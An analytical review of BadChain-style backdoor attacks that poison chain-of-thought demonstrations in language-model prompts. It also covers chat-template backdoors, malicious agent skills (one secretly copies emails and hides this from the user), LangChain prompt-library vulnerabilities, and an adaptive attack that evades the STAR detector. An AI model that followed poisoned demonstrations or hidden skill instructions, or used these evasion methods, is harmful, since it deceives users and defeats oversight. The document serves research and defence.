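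Each model answered under two prompting strategies: standard chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, in which the model answers ten times and the software takes the most common answer.

Xiang and colleagues report two success rates, ASR and the rate of target answers. In practice, ASR is the share of triggered questions on which the model reproduces the inserted step. The paper's wording seems to require the target answer as well, but then ASR could never be higher than the rate of target answers, and it often is. Their conference slides describe ASR as how often the inserted step occurs.

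The stricter measure, ASRt, is the share of triggered questions on which the final answer exactly matches the attacker's target. If the model miscounts the chocolates as 38 and then multiplies by 2.1 to get 79.8, the response counts towards ASR but not ASRt, because the target was 81.9.

The ASR column gives the paper's headline averages. The remaining columns are averages calculated here from its other results in the same way, across both triggers, both strategies and all six benchmarks.

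| Model | Accuracy without an attack | ASR | ASRt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama2 | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38.1% |
| PaLM2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

Much of the gap between the two rates comes from the models' ordinary errors. On GSM8K, GPT-4 with standard prompting and the text-face trigger had an ASR of 97.0% and an ASRt of 89.0%. It normally answered 91.2% of those questions correctly. On MATH, Llama2 copied the extra step 82.4% of the time (ASR) but gave the target answer only 5.0% of the time (ASRt). ASRt is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer.

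For comparison, the researchers ran two versions of an earlier attack from *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 assessment of GPT models. Both put the trigger and a wrong answer into the demonstrations without an extra step, and their ASR never exceeded 18.3%. Their ASRt was sometimes higher on StrategyQA, reaching 42.4% on PaLM2. But PaLM2 also got 39.4% of the questions in that test wrong without the trigger, so the poisoned examples had mostly made it worse at the task.

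Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy and the highest ASR, which fits this conclusion, and self-consistency raised or matched the ASR in 41 of 48 comparisons. PaLM2 fits less well because it was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but had a slightly higher ASR. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

To stay hidden, a backdoor must also leave the model's accuracy on ordinary questions nearly unchanged. GPT-4's clean accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.2% to 90.9% with the text face as the trigger. Llama2's fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on the same benchmark with the rare phrase, a drop that a developer who tested the prompt would probably notice. The researchers poisoned four of GPT-4's eight GSM8K demonstrations. When they raised the share much further, its clean accuracy fell to near zero, apparently because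 the model had too few clean examples for contrast and applied the extra step to every question.

### Access to the demonstrations and the question

Poisoned demonstrations do little by themselves, because the trigger also has to be in the victim's question. On arithmetic, its position matters too. The attack success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K was 97.0% with the text face at the end of the question, as in the demonstrations, but 6.0% with it in the middle and 10.0% with it at the beginning. The corresponding rates on ASDiv were 95.6%, 17.0% and 27.0%.

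The trigger's position mattered much less in the non-mathematical tasks, where ASR stayed above 90% wherever the trigger was. But in CSQA, moving the trigger to the middle cut the stricter measure, ASRt, from 87.4% to 22.0%, even though it left ASR at 99.0%. An attacker with only rough control over where the trigger appears in the question therefore can't count on the published rates.

The attacker's two kinds of access may come from different sources. In the refund system, the demonstrations come with a downloaded template and the question comes from a customer. A template author who wanted to harm ordinary customers would also have to get the trigger into their messages, because a phrase the researchers chose for its rarity is unlikely to appear there by chance.

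The same author could instead submit their own refund claim containing the trigger. This wouldn't require altering another person's message, but the victim would be the retailer. BadChain's stated goal is to change the answer to a victim user's question, so this would be a different threat model, even though the model would receive the same kind of prompt.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that BadChain assumes only ordinary API access to the model, but that the attacker must also be able to read and edit the user's prompt. Readers can easily miss this second requirement when a paper's notation treats the prompt as one object. For example, *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the user's input as the demonstrations joined to the query, although in many products the user has never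 seen the demonstrations.

### The paper's case for its access assumption

Xiang and colleagues describe control of the user's prompt as the standard assumption in earlier backdoor attacks on language models, and cite three papers. In one, by Kandpal and colleagues, the attacker needs a trigger in the query but doesn't control the demonstrations. BadChain requires control of the demonstrations as well, so that paper is only a partial precedent.

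The paper then describes two practical scenarios. In one, a user gets help from a third-party prompt engineering service that turns out to be malicious. The evidence is a footnote linking to AI prompt listings on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The listings make it plausible that some people use prompts written by strangers, but they don't show that any seller has poisoned a prompt, or that a seller can add a trigger to the buyer's questions after delivering one. A service that relays every question to the model could add a trigger, but that is a different business from selling prompts.

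The other scenario is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. Xiang and colleagues cite a general survey of such attacks from 2016, which supports the undisputed point that attackers can intercept communications. Because the survey was published years before chatbots based on large language models were in wide use, it isn't evidence of how often anyone could intercept a modern model's prompts. Xiang and colleagues also suggest that the attacker might compromise the chatbot or a tool that formats its input. That would give the attacker control of part of the application, which is a stronger position than listening on a network.

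Both scenarios are possible, and a paper about whether an attack works doesn't have to measure how often criminals could use it. But researchers have repeated the justification without strengthening it. Park and colleagues list interception, third-party prompting services and customised versions of commercial models as routes for the attack, but give no incident or measurement for any of them.

### Shuffling the reasoning

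The researchers tested two defences that change the demonstrations before the model reads them. Shuffle puts the reasoning steps of each demonstration in random order, while Shuffle++ scrambles all the words of the reasoning. Both are meant to break the connection between the inserted step and the wrong answer. The table gives GPT-4's results with the text face and standard prompting. Accuracy is for prompts with only unpoisoned demonstrations, so it shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

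| Benchmark | ASR: no defence | ASR: Shuffle | ASR: Shuffle++ | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: Shuffle | Accuracy: Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
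| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

Xiang and colleagues judge both defences ineffective, which is fair for mathematics but too harsh for CSQA and StrategyQA. On mathematics, Shuffle leaves more than a quarter of the attacks working, while Shuffle++ stops almost all of them but lowers accuracy by 23 to 38 percentage points. On CSQA and StrategyQA, Shuffle++ cuts ASR to 5.3% and 0.7%, and accuracy falls by 3.8 points on each. A refund decision is closer to StrategyQA than to arithmetic, so that loss of accuracy might be acceptable there. Like adding clean examples, though, shuffling is mainly useful to someone who can't replace the suspect demonstrations, such as a company that hosts the model.

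### Tests on newer models

The original experiments used models from 2023. While studying how to detect the attack, Park and colleagues repeated it on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3. They describe an attack as successful when the model follows the malicious reasoning to a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the larger model was more vulnerable in both families: the attack succeeded 69.6% of the time on Llama3 8B and 84.8% on Llama3.3 70B, and 54.8% on Qwen3 8B and 68.0% on Qwen3 32B. On CSQA the order reversed for Qwen3, with 95.2% for the smaller model and 57.2% for the larger. Size and reasoning ability don't reliably predict how vulnerable a model is.

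No published test of BadChain seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from similar attacks, and it is mixed. Foerster and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples whose reasoning switched to a different problem while the question and final answer stayed correct. With the largest number of poisoned samples, the model switched to a different problem in 63.75% of its reasoning traces but in only 14.00% of its answers. It often corrected itself, or returned to its normal method when it began to write the answer.

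This is encouraging for defenders, though it may not carry over to BadChain, which changes the demonstrated answers as well as the reasoning. The original paper contains one hint of the same behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger, it once computed the inflated answer of 126%, rejected it as unreasonable for the question, and dropped the extra step.

By contrast, *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 93.8% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 across several kinds of task. DarkMind puts its malicious rule in the instructions of a custom assistant, so it needs no poisoned demonstrations. Reasoning models are expected to follow their developer's instructions, but much less so to copy a strange step from an example. The o1 result is therefore weak evidence of how well BadChain would work on the same model.

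### Whether prompt access makes the attack unnecessary

An obvious objection to BadChain is that an attacker who can rewrite the demonstrations and the user's question could tell the model directly what to answer. If the attacker can also access the model's reply, they could change the answer there and leave the prompt alone.

The available comparisons support the objection. Park and colleagues tested a different published attack that puts a conditional rule in the system instructions. For arithmetic, it was enough to tell the model in one sentence to multiply the final answer by 2.1 if a certain two-letter string appeared. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kind of instruction with BadChain on classification, counting how often texts containing the trigger got the target label. On Llama2-7B, the instruction succeeded on 100% of film reviews and 97.6% of news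 stories, against 69.75% and 32.38% for BadChain. BadChain was designed for reasoning, so the test doesn't favour it, but the instruction was also much simpler to write.

Poisoned examples may be easier to hide than malicious instructions, depending on who reviews the prompt. A developer who reads the demonstrations in a mathematics template will probably notice that two sisters can't have 81.9 chocolates left. This makes BadChain easier to detect than the attack by Zhao and colleagues, whose poisoned examples have correct labels. An inserted step would be harder to spot in the refund system, where it might say that a customer who mentions a certain occasion qualifies for a goodwill exception. A new employee reviewing the template could easily mistake that for real policy, and no calculation would expose it.

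Poisoned examples may also be harder for software to detect than malicious instructions. Park and colleagues ran Onion, an older detector that looks for words that make a text unusually improbable, on outputs from both attacks. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama3 8B, Onion averaged 0.76 across the five benchmarks for the instruction attack and 0.56 for BadChain with the text face. This is only modest evidence for the concealment argument because the two attacks also used different triggers.

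Their own detector, STAR, did far better by asking how much the model's reasoning depends on the prompt. For each token rₜ of the reasoning, it computes

sₜ = log P(rₜ | p, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

which is large when the token is likely given the prompt but unlikely without it. Multiplying a finished answer by 2.1 is a good example. STAR then keeps a running total,

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

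where the constant k stops small differences from accumulating. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, AUROC was at least 0.988 for BadChain on every benchmark. The defender needs the model's probabilities, so this mainly helps providers and companies that run open models.

Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about STAR and moves the distortion to the start of the reasoning. In some of their tests this attack was both effective and hard to detect, although they conclude that such an attacker can't achieve both. On StrategyQA, the modified attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Qwen3 32B, and STAR caught only about a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Against Llama3.3 70B, it succeeded 60.0% of the time and STAR caught almost none. So a provider can't rely on statistical detection alone to catch hidden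 attacks.

The user may be the person least likely to be fooled, at least where the product displays the model's reasoning. A high ASR means that the model usually writes out the inserted step, including the trigger. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a GDP forecast that BadChain multiplies by 2.1, but an economist who saw the multiplication, or just the doubled forecast, would be suspicious. If the product hides the reasoning, users can't see the extra step, but they couldn't see an instruction that dictates the answer either.

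Another reply is that a backdoor lets the attacker choose when the system fails, so the retailer can test its template on a hundred ordinary claims and find nothing wrong. This is an advantage over an instruction to approve everything, but not over a conditional instruction, which is just as selective. It also adds little for an attacker who intercepts each message and can decide case by case whether to interfere. Selective activation is most useful to an attacker who loses access to the template but can still influence a later input, such as a dishonest customer who helped write the refund template.

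*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a version with physical effects. Poisoned demonstrations cause a language model to write a faulty program for a robot or vehicle when the user's request contains a trigger word. The fault stays dormant until a particular object appears in the machine's camera view. The attacker can't dictate the machine's decision in advance, because the situation doesn't exist yet when the model writes the code. The objection is therefore much weaker here, although a trigger word still has to get into the request.

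The best reply is that an attacker who writes once to a shared prompt can affect every later query that uses it, including queries nobody could have foreseen. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, make persistence the central difference between poisoning a system prompt and injecting text through a user's message. The reply applies to shared templates and custom assistants with many users, but not to a man-in-the-middle who has to alter every message separately.

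Even shared templates only partly help a BadChain attacker. Editing the template once poisons the demonstrations in every prompt built from it, but each query still needs its own trigger. A freelancer who sells a poisoned prompt and has no further access to it may therefore affect thousands of prompts but probably won't change any answers. Guo and colleagues say the need to intercept queries is one of the conditions that make attacks like BadChain a "largely theoretical threat".

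DarkMind removes that requirement by using triggers that arise in the model's own reasoning, so the user's question stays untouched. Its malicious instruction might tell the model to change a plus sign to a minus whenever an addition comes up, or to finish the calculation and then append a step if a certain operator appeared along the way. *Thought-Transfer* groups DarkMind with BadChain as an attack that needs intervention while the model is in use, but DarkMind's attacker finishes writing the instruction before the first user arrives. The attacker gives up some control, since they can't choose which users will ask a question that involves addition.

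In SABER, an attack on code generation that Foerster and colleagues describe, the victim asks a malicious model to improve a prompt, then pastes the result into a separate coding model. The malicious model sees all of what the user asks, so it can poison the reasoning and choose a trigger that already appears in the request. This is close to the prompt service in BadChain's threat model, but here the user hands over each request voluntarily. Such a service could also return a prompt that openly asks for bad code, but the user is about to read and paste it, so concealment matters more than it would for an attacker who intercepts prompts.

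## Templates, shared prompts and agent skills from third parties

The refund system's eight demonstrations came from a public template that a stranger wrote. If many developers work this way, an attacker can get write access to a prompt by publishing something useful and waiting for people to copy it. BadChain relies on a similar idea when it suggests that a victim might use a third-party prompt service. Public prompt libraries, agent skills and downloadable model files now give attackers the same opportunity.

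### Evidence that developers run strangers' prompts

Claims that users adopt third-party prompt templates usually come without data. In Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the researcher Shuai Zhao says that users "often adopt publicly available or shared prompt templates" but gives no figures. Zhao was discussing ProAttack, which poisons training data, so its success rates don't help test the claim.

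LangChain, which makes open-source libraries for building applications on language models, runs a public prompt library as part of its LangSmith platform. Its software lets an application fetch a public prompt by its owner and name, so the company evidently expected some developers to do this. After researchers found a security flaw in the library, LangChain described the users of malicious public prompts as "a small subset of our user base", according to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*. The company gave no number and had an interest in making the problem sound small.

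The evidence is much stronger for model files and skills. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF model files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, each used in about 575 files on average. A chat template is the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model takes as input. Model developers often let volunteers produce these files, so many users run a template that reached them through a stranger.

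TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes a harmless test skill that the security firm AIR says reached 26,000 agents. Both figures come from companies that sell security products, and a download count can include repeat installations.

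These numbers don't show whether anyone read the text before using it. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers use public prompts without reading them, or how many products contain few-shot templates from public libraries. The claim is well supported for skills and model files, but plausible and unmeasured for templates like the retailer's.

### From publication to use

Suppose the retailer's developer takes the template from a public library. The author publishes it, the developer's software downloads it and turns it into a working prompt, and the application then uses that prompt for every customer. Three controls could stop a malicious change along the way:

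- Review means that a person or a scanner examines the text before it goes into service.
- Pinning means that the software always fetches one exact version, often identified by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and ignores later ones.
- A signature lets the software check that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since.

| Stage | How a malicious change could get in | What could stop it | What would still get through |
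|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The author writes bad examples, or a thief takes over the author's account | Review by the library, or a signature if the thief lacks the author's key | Plausible bad examples from the genuine author |
| Download | The author changes the prompt after the developer has read it | Pinning to the version that the developer read | Anything the developer missed in that version |
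| Loading | The file contains settings as well as text | Software that rejects the settings or asks for consent | Bad text |
| Use | The corrupted template shapes each decision | Tests, and a person who approves refunds | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests |

A developer who copies a template's text into the application's code has effectively pinned it, because the author's later edits don't affect the copy. An application that fetches the latest version whenever it starts will pick up those edits, including any made after the developer reviewed the template. A single edit can therefore reach every application that loads the template this way.

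Pinning an early copy would have protected users from the attackers in TechRadar's report, who cloned harmless skills and later added code to steal credentials. It would not have helped against AIR's test, in which the skill pointed to a web address and AIR swapped the content there after the skill had passed its checks. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the test through the pull request, the review and the file on GitHub. A pinned copy of the skill would still have fetched the new content, and a signature would have been valid because AIR was the genuine author. The practical rule is to pin everything a prompt refers to, or to refuse prompts that fetch further instructions.

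### CVE-2026-45134: prompts that carry settings

A public prompt can contain more than text. In May 2026, LangChain disclosed a vulnerability (CVE-2026-45134) in the LangSmith SDK, the library that connects developers' code to LangSmith. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) reproduces the full advisory.

When an application fetches a prompt from LangSmith, it receives a manifest from which the SDK rebuilds software objects. The manifest can contain the prompt's text, the name of a model, the address of the server that receives requests, extra headers for those requests, and other settings. It can also refer to secrets. If the developer has enabled a particular option, the SDK loads the manifest by reading values from the application's environment, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

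LangChain supports these features deliberately. The flaw was that older versions of the SDK treated a stranger's prompt in the same way as one from the developer's own organisation. An application was exposed when all three of these conditions held:

1. It fetched a public prompt by its owner and name.
2. An untrusted or compromised account had published or changed that prompt.
3. The application used the prompt without checking its contents independently.

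In terms of the earlier formula, the first condition provides selection and the second gives the attacker write access. The third removes the review that might have stopped the attack. An attacker in this position could replace the retailer's eight demonstrations, and the advisory lists changed behaviour among the realistic effects. It also lists a worse one, in which a manifest that names the attacker's server as the model's address would send that server the retailer's prompts, retrieved documents and possibly access keys. The severity score rates the threat to confidentiality as high and the threat to integrity, which covers unauthorised changes, as low.

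The fix blocks public prompts by default, starting with version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript. To use one, a developer must set the option dangerously_pull_public_prompt. The advisory recommends doing so only after reviewing the prompt, since trusting the account that published it isn't enough. The change makes the risk visible but doesn't inspect any text, so a retailer that wants the refund template will set the option and receive the same eight examples. The option also stays on when the author changes the prompt. It is therefore worth pinning the prompt's version too.

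The new block doesn't apply to prompts from the developer's own organisation, which the application fetches by name without specifying an owner. A stranger can't publish to the organisation, but someone with a leaked access key or a colleague's compromised account can replace a prompt without triggering any warning. LangChain leaves this risk to the customer, who has to protect the keys, manage the accounts and review prompts as carefully as code. A threat model for this attack must therefore specify how the attacker got the credentials, and evidence about public prompt libraries is irrelevant to it.

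The advisory mentions no real attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-45134* lists an EPSS score of 0.0020, a statistical estimate of a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. About 90% of catalogued vulnerabilities score higher. Because the score is a forecast, it doesn't rule out past attacks, but it doesn't support the claim that attacks are common.

### AgentSmith: a shared agent with a hidden proxy

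Noma Security had already reported a similar weakness on LangSmith's website to LangChain, on 29 October 2024. It became public in June 2025 under the name AgentSmith. According to The Hacker News, the attacker creates an agent, sets it to send requests through a server the attacker controls, and shares it in the public library. A user who tries the agent sends everything to that server, including prompts, attachments and possibly an OpenAI access key. If the user clones the agent into a company's workspace, the setting is copied too and the leak continues.

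Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* notes that the attacker's server could alter the model's replies as well as read the traffic. As with BadChain, an attacker who can alter the replies does not need to poison a demonstration.

Noma demonstrated the attack and rated its severity at 8.8, but neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that criminals had used it. Alger (2025) also reported no known exploitation. LangChain's finding carries some weight because the company runs the library and could presumably search it for suspicious settings. Victims would have had little chance of noticing the attack. AgentSmith is therefore good evidence that a shared prompt could give an attacker control, but it doesn't show how often this has happened.

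LangChain deployed its fix on 6 November 2024, eight days after the report. The fix added a warning for users who tried to clone an agent with a custom proxy and a permanent banner on such agents' pages. These warnings were for people using the website, whereas CVE-2026-45134 concerned a similar setting that reached applications through code, where no one would see a banner.

### Controlling a template or only its values

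A third LangChain vulnerability, CVE-2025-65106, helps to separate two kinds of access that papers on prompt attacks sometimes blur. The retailer's template might end like this:

> Customer's message: {message}
> Decision:

The customer controls only x, the value that goes into the slot in braces. Whoever supplies the template controls the instruction I, the demonstrations C and the wording around x.

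Corgea's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* reproduces the advisory for a LangChain vulnerability affecting applications that let outsiders supply the template. A slot in the template could read an object's internal properties as well as a simple value. With some kinds of objects, an attacker could follow those properties to sensitive data such as the application's environment. An attacker who controlled only the value couldn't do this, because LangChain inserted the value as ordinary text.

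LangChain fixed the problem for its simplest template format by accepting only plain names in slots. It also restricted two other formats as a precaution, but later lifted the restriction on one of them, Jinja2, because it broke legitimate templates. Jinja2 is a small programming language with conditions and loops, and LangChain advises developers to accept Jinja2 templates only from trusted sources.

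According to the advisory, most applications are not vulnerable because they use no templates or hard-code them. A threat model in which the attacker edits the template therefore requires either an application that accepts templates from its users or a compromised source from which the developer copies templates.

### Chat templates in model files

A retailer that runs its own open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) depends on another template that it probably never sees. The GGUF format stores the model's weights and its chat template in one file. The template, often a Jinja2 program, runs on every request. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, someone downloads a genuine file, changes the template but not the weights, and republishes the file.

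Write T for the original template, m for the conversation, τ for a trigger phrase and π for the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ does the following:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)) if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

"Prepend" means the instruction goes in front of the developer's own system prompt, where models tend to give it great authority. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses a simpler formula, in which the template always inserts the backdoor instruction before the message. In Fogel and colleagues' version, an ordinary prompt contains nothing suspicious, so a developer who inspects a few won't find the attack.

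The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and models included the attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. Results with agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to hostile instructions, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 61% on Mistral-8B, but 19% on Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

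BadChain and the format version of ICLAttack both need a change to each query, and a template that can test a condition could also make that change automatically. After a single edit, a Jinja2 program could, for example, add the trigger whenever a message mentions a certain product. An ordinary prompt template in Jinja2 could do the same. Fogel and colleagues inserted instructions and did not test this with demonstrations.

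Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about a poisoned file that the researchers uploaded. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and this file's template contained only ordinary text and logic. GGUF files also have no signatures linking a copy to its original developer. The researchers recommend comparing the template line by line with the one in the developer's official repository, which would expose the extra lines. This is easy for a retailer checking one file, but a platform that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. A platform could start by reviewing the rare templates, since only 3,130 distinct ones are in circulation.

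These results show what an attacker could do with a republished model. The researchers supplied the poisoned files and later removed them, and the paper reports no criminal use of the method. A retailer that uses a model hosted by OpenAI or another provider doesn't load a GGUF file, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

### Skills and rules files

Agent skills are the closest modern equivalent of the retailer's downloaded template. *MalSkillBench* (2026) identifies three places for malicious content in a skill: the metadata, which an attacker can use to make the agent more likely to choose the skill; the written instructions; and any scripts that come with them. Template authors rarely need to influence whether their template is chosen.

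Rules files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, are distributed with a project. Someone who gets a change accepted into the project, or persuades a developer to download a new project, can therefore write to the agent's prompt. There are fewer reports of real attacks through these files than through skills. Google Cloud describes a malicious tasks.json file linked to a known group of attackers, but this was a code editor settings file designed to download and run code when a developer opened the folder, and it didn't depend on a language model's response.

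The best-documented cases come from ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the OpenClaw agent. In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

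Two academic studies searched more widely for malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public code. They searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials and watched what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that triggered an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) combined fixed rules with a language model to scan 150,108 skills in seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them.

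Security companies have also published counts. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads, and Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) gives figures from the antivirus company ESET.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
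| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |

The shares differ so much partly because the researchers looked in different places and counted different things. Koi examined one marketplace during a surge of malicious uploads, and a single campaign accounted for 335 of its 341 cases. Liu and colleagues required suspicious behaviour in a 60-second test, so they describe their count as a lower limit. They checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If that rate held for all 4,130, they missed about 78 such attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the test hadn't activated, and the paper doesn't establish how many of those were harmful.

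Marketplace scans have not kept malicious skills out. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security checks. ClawHub introduced stronger screening after the February reports, but in an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a malicious skill that one marketplace listed as having passed three security audits. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic scans add-ons only for companies on its Enterprise plan and tells other customers to read the code themselves.

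### What the malicious skills did

Most of these malicious skills stole data or installed malware. In Koi's main campaign, the instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) found hundreds of skills that delivered similar software, and ESET describes others that installed a cryptocurrency miner or stole login keys. In the autumn, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported another large group. In *MalSkills*, 359 of the 400 confirmed cases involved data theft, and 26 involved overriding or deceiving the agent.

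Liu and colleagues found a similar division. They classified 110 of their 157 skills as "data thieves", which download and run outside code, and 16 as "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions without running outside code. But one publisher produced 85 of the 157, and at least 83 of those ran outside code. Without that publisher, hijackers make up about a fifth of the remaining 72 skills. More attackers may therefore be interested in manipulating agents than the overall figure of about 10% suggests.

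Written instructions mattered even in skills designed to steal data. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in scripts. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and not to tell the user. Another copied a genuine presentation skill almost exactly but added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change how an agent behaves the next time it starts. These cases resemble attacks on in-context learning because text in the prompt steers the model. But they use direct commands, and none of the studies reports a skill that worked by poisoning demonstrations.

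The absence of poisoned demonstrations from these counts is weak evidence that nobody has published any, because the studies could easily have missed one. Suppose a returns skill contained eight worked examples that were too generous to customers who mentioned a certain occasion. It wouldn't read any credentials, contact an unknown server or run hidden code. Liu and colleagues' procedure would probably never have sent such a skill to a human reviewer, because reviewers saw only skills that behaved suspiciously in the test environment. A virus scanner would have even less reason to flag it.

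A simpler explanation is that theft is more profitable than poisoning examples. Stolen passwords are valuable whatever the victim uses the agent for, and the same malicious program works on thousands of people. Someone who poisons refund examples has to know which shops use them and have a way to profit from the wrong decisions. A skill can also include a script that runs with the user's permissions, and an attacker who can run code on the victim's computer seldom needs to influence a model through examples.

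A paper on poisoned demonstrations can reasonably cite ClawHub to show that attackers get their text into other people's prompts. It still has to answer the objection raised against BadChain, because a plain command or a script would usually work too. The objection is easier to answer where a platform accepts only text, or where the attacker wants a particular decision and needs it to survive a review. For example, a dishonest customer could publish a returns skill that is slightly too generous, then claim refunds from the shops that install it. This attacker has an accessible way into the shops' prompts and a reason to avoid anything that looks like malware.

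## Tampering and interception inside the delivery chain

A retailer could avoid the risks of public templates by writing all eight demonstrations itself. An attacker might still change them before they reach the model, or change the customer's message on its way to the retailer. Papers on prompt attacks often call this a man-in-the-middle attack. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) defines it formally for factual questions. The attacker applies a change χ to a question q whose correct answer is a, and the attack succeeds if the model g gets the changed question wrong:

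g(χ(q)) ≠ a

The definition counts only questions that the model would otherwise answer correctly. It fits any attacker who can apply χ, so a threat model still has to establish where that attacker could read and rewrite the text.

### Where encryption stops protecting the prompt

When a customer sends a refund request, the browser encrypts it with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, and the retailer's server decrypts it. The application and its libraries then build the prompt, encrypt it again and send it to the model's provider, often through a gateway. A gateway, or API router, is software that lets an application reach many providers' models through one address and manages the access keys.

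*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a gateway ends the application's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. The gateway therefore holds the full prompt and the model's answer as plain text. TLS protects the text from someone listening between two machines, but not from whoever controls one of them. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a router operator who has authorised access to the traffic and so doesn't need to break any encryption.

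| Point in the chain | What is readable there | What an attacker there can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser | The message and the displayed reply | The message (x) and what the customer sees |
| The retailer's tool for editing prompts | The instruction and demonstrations | I and C, for every later request |
| The application and its libraries | The whole prompt, the reply and any stored keys | The prompt, the reply and the refund itself |
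| Gateway | The whole prompt, the reply and the providers' keys | The prompt and the reply |
| Provider | The whole prompt and the reply | The prompt, the reply and the model |

The next machine in the chain usually can't detect that a prompt was changed. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) points out that when a modified browser or app sends a request, the server receives valid, authenticated text with nothing to distinguish the user's words from added ones.

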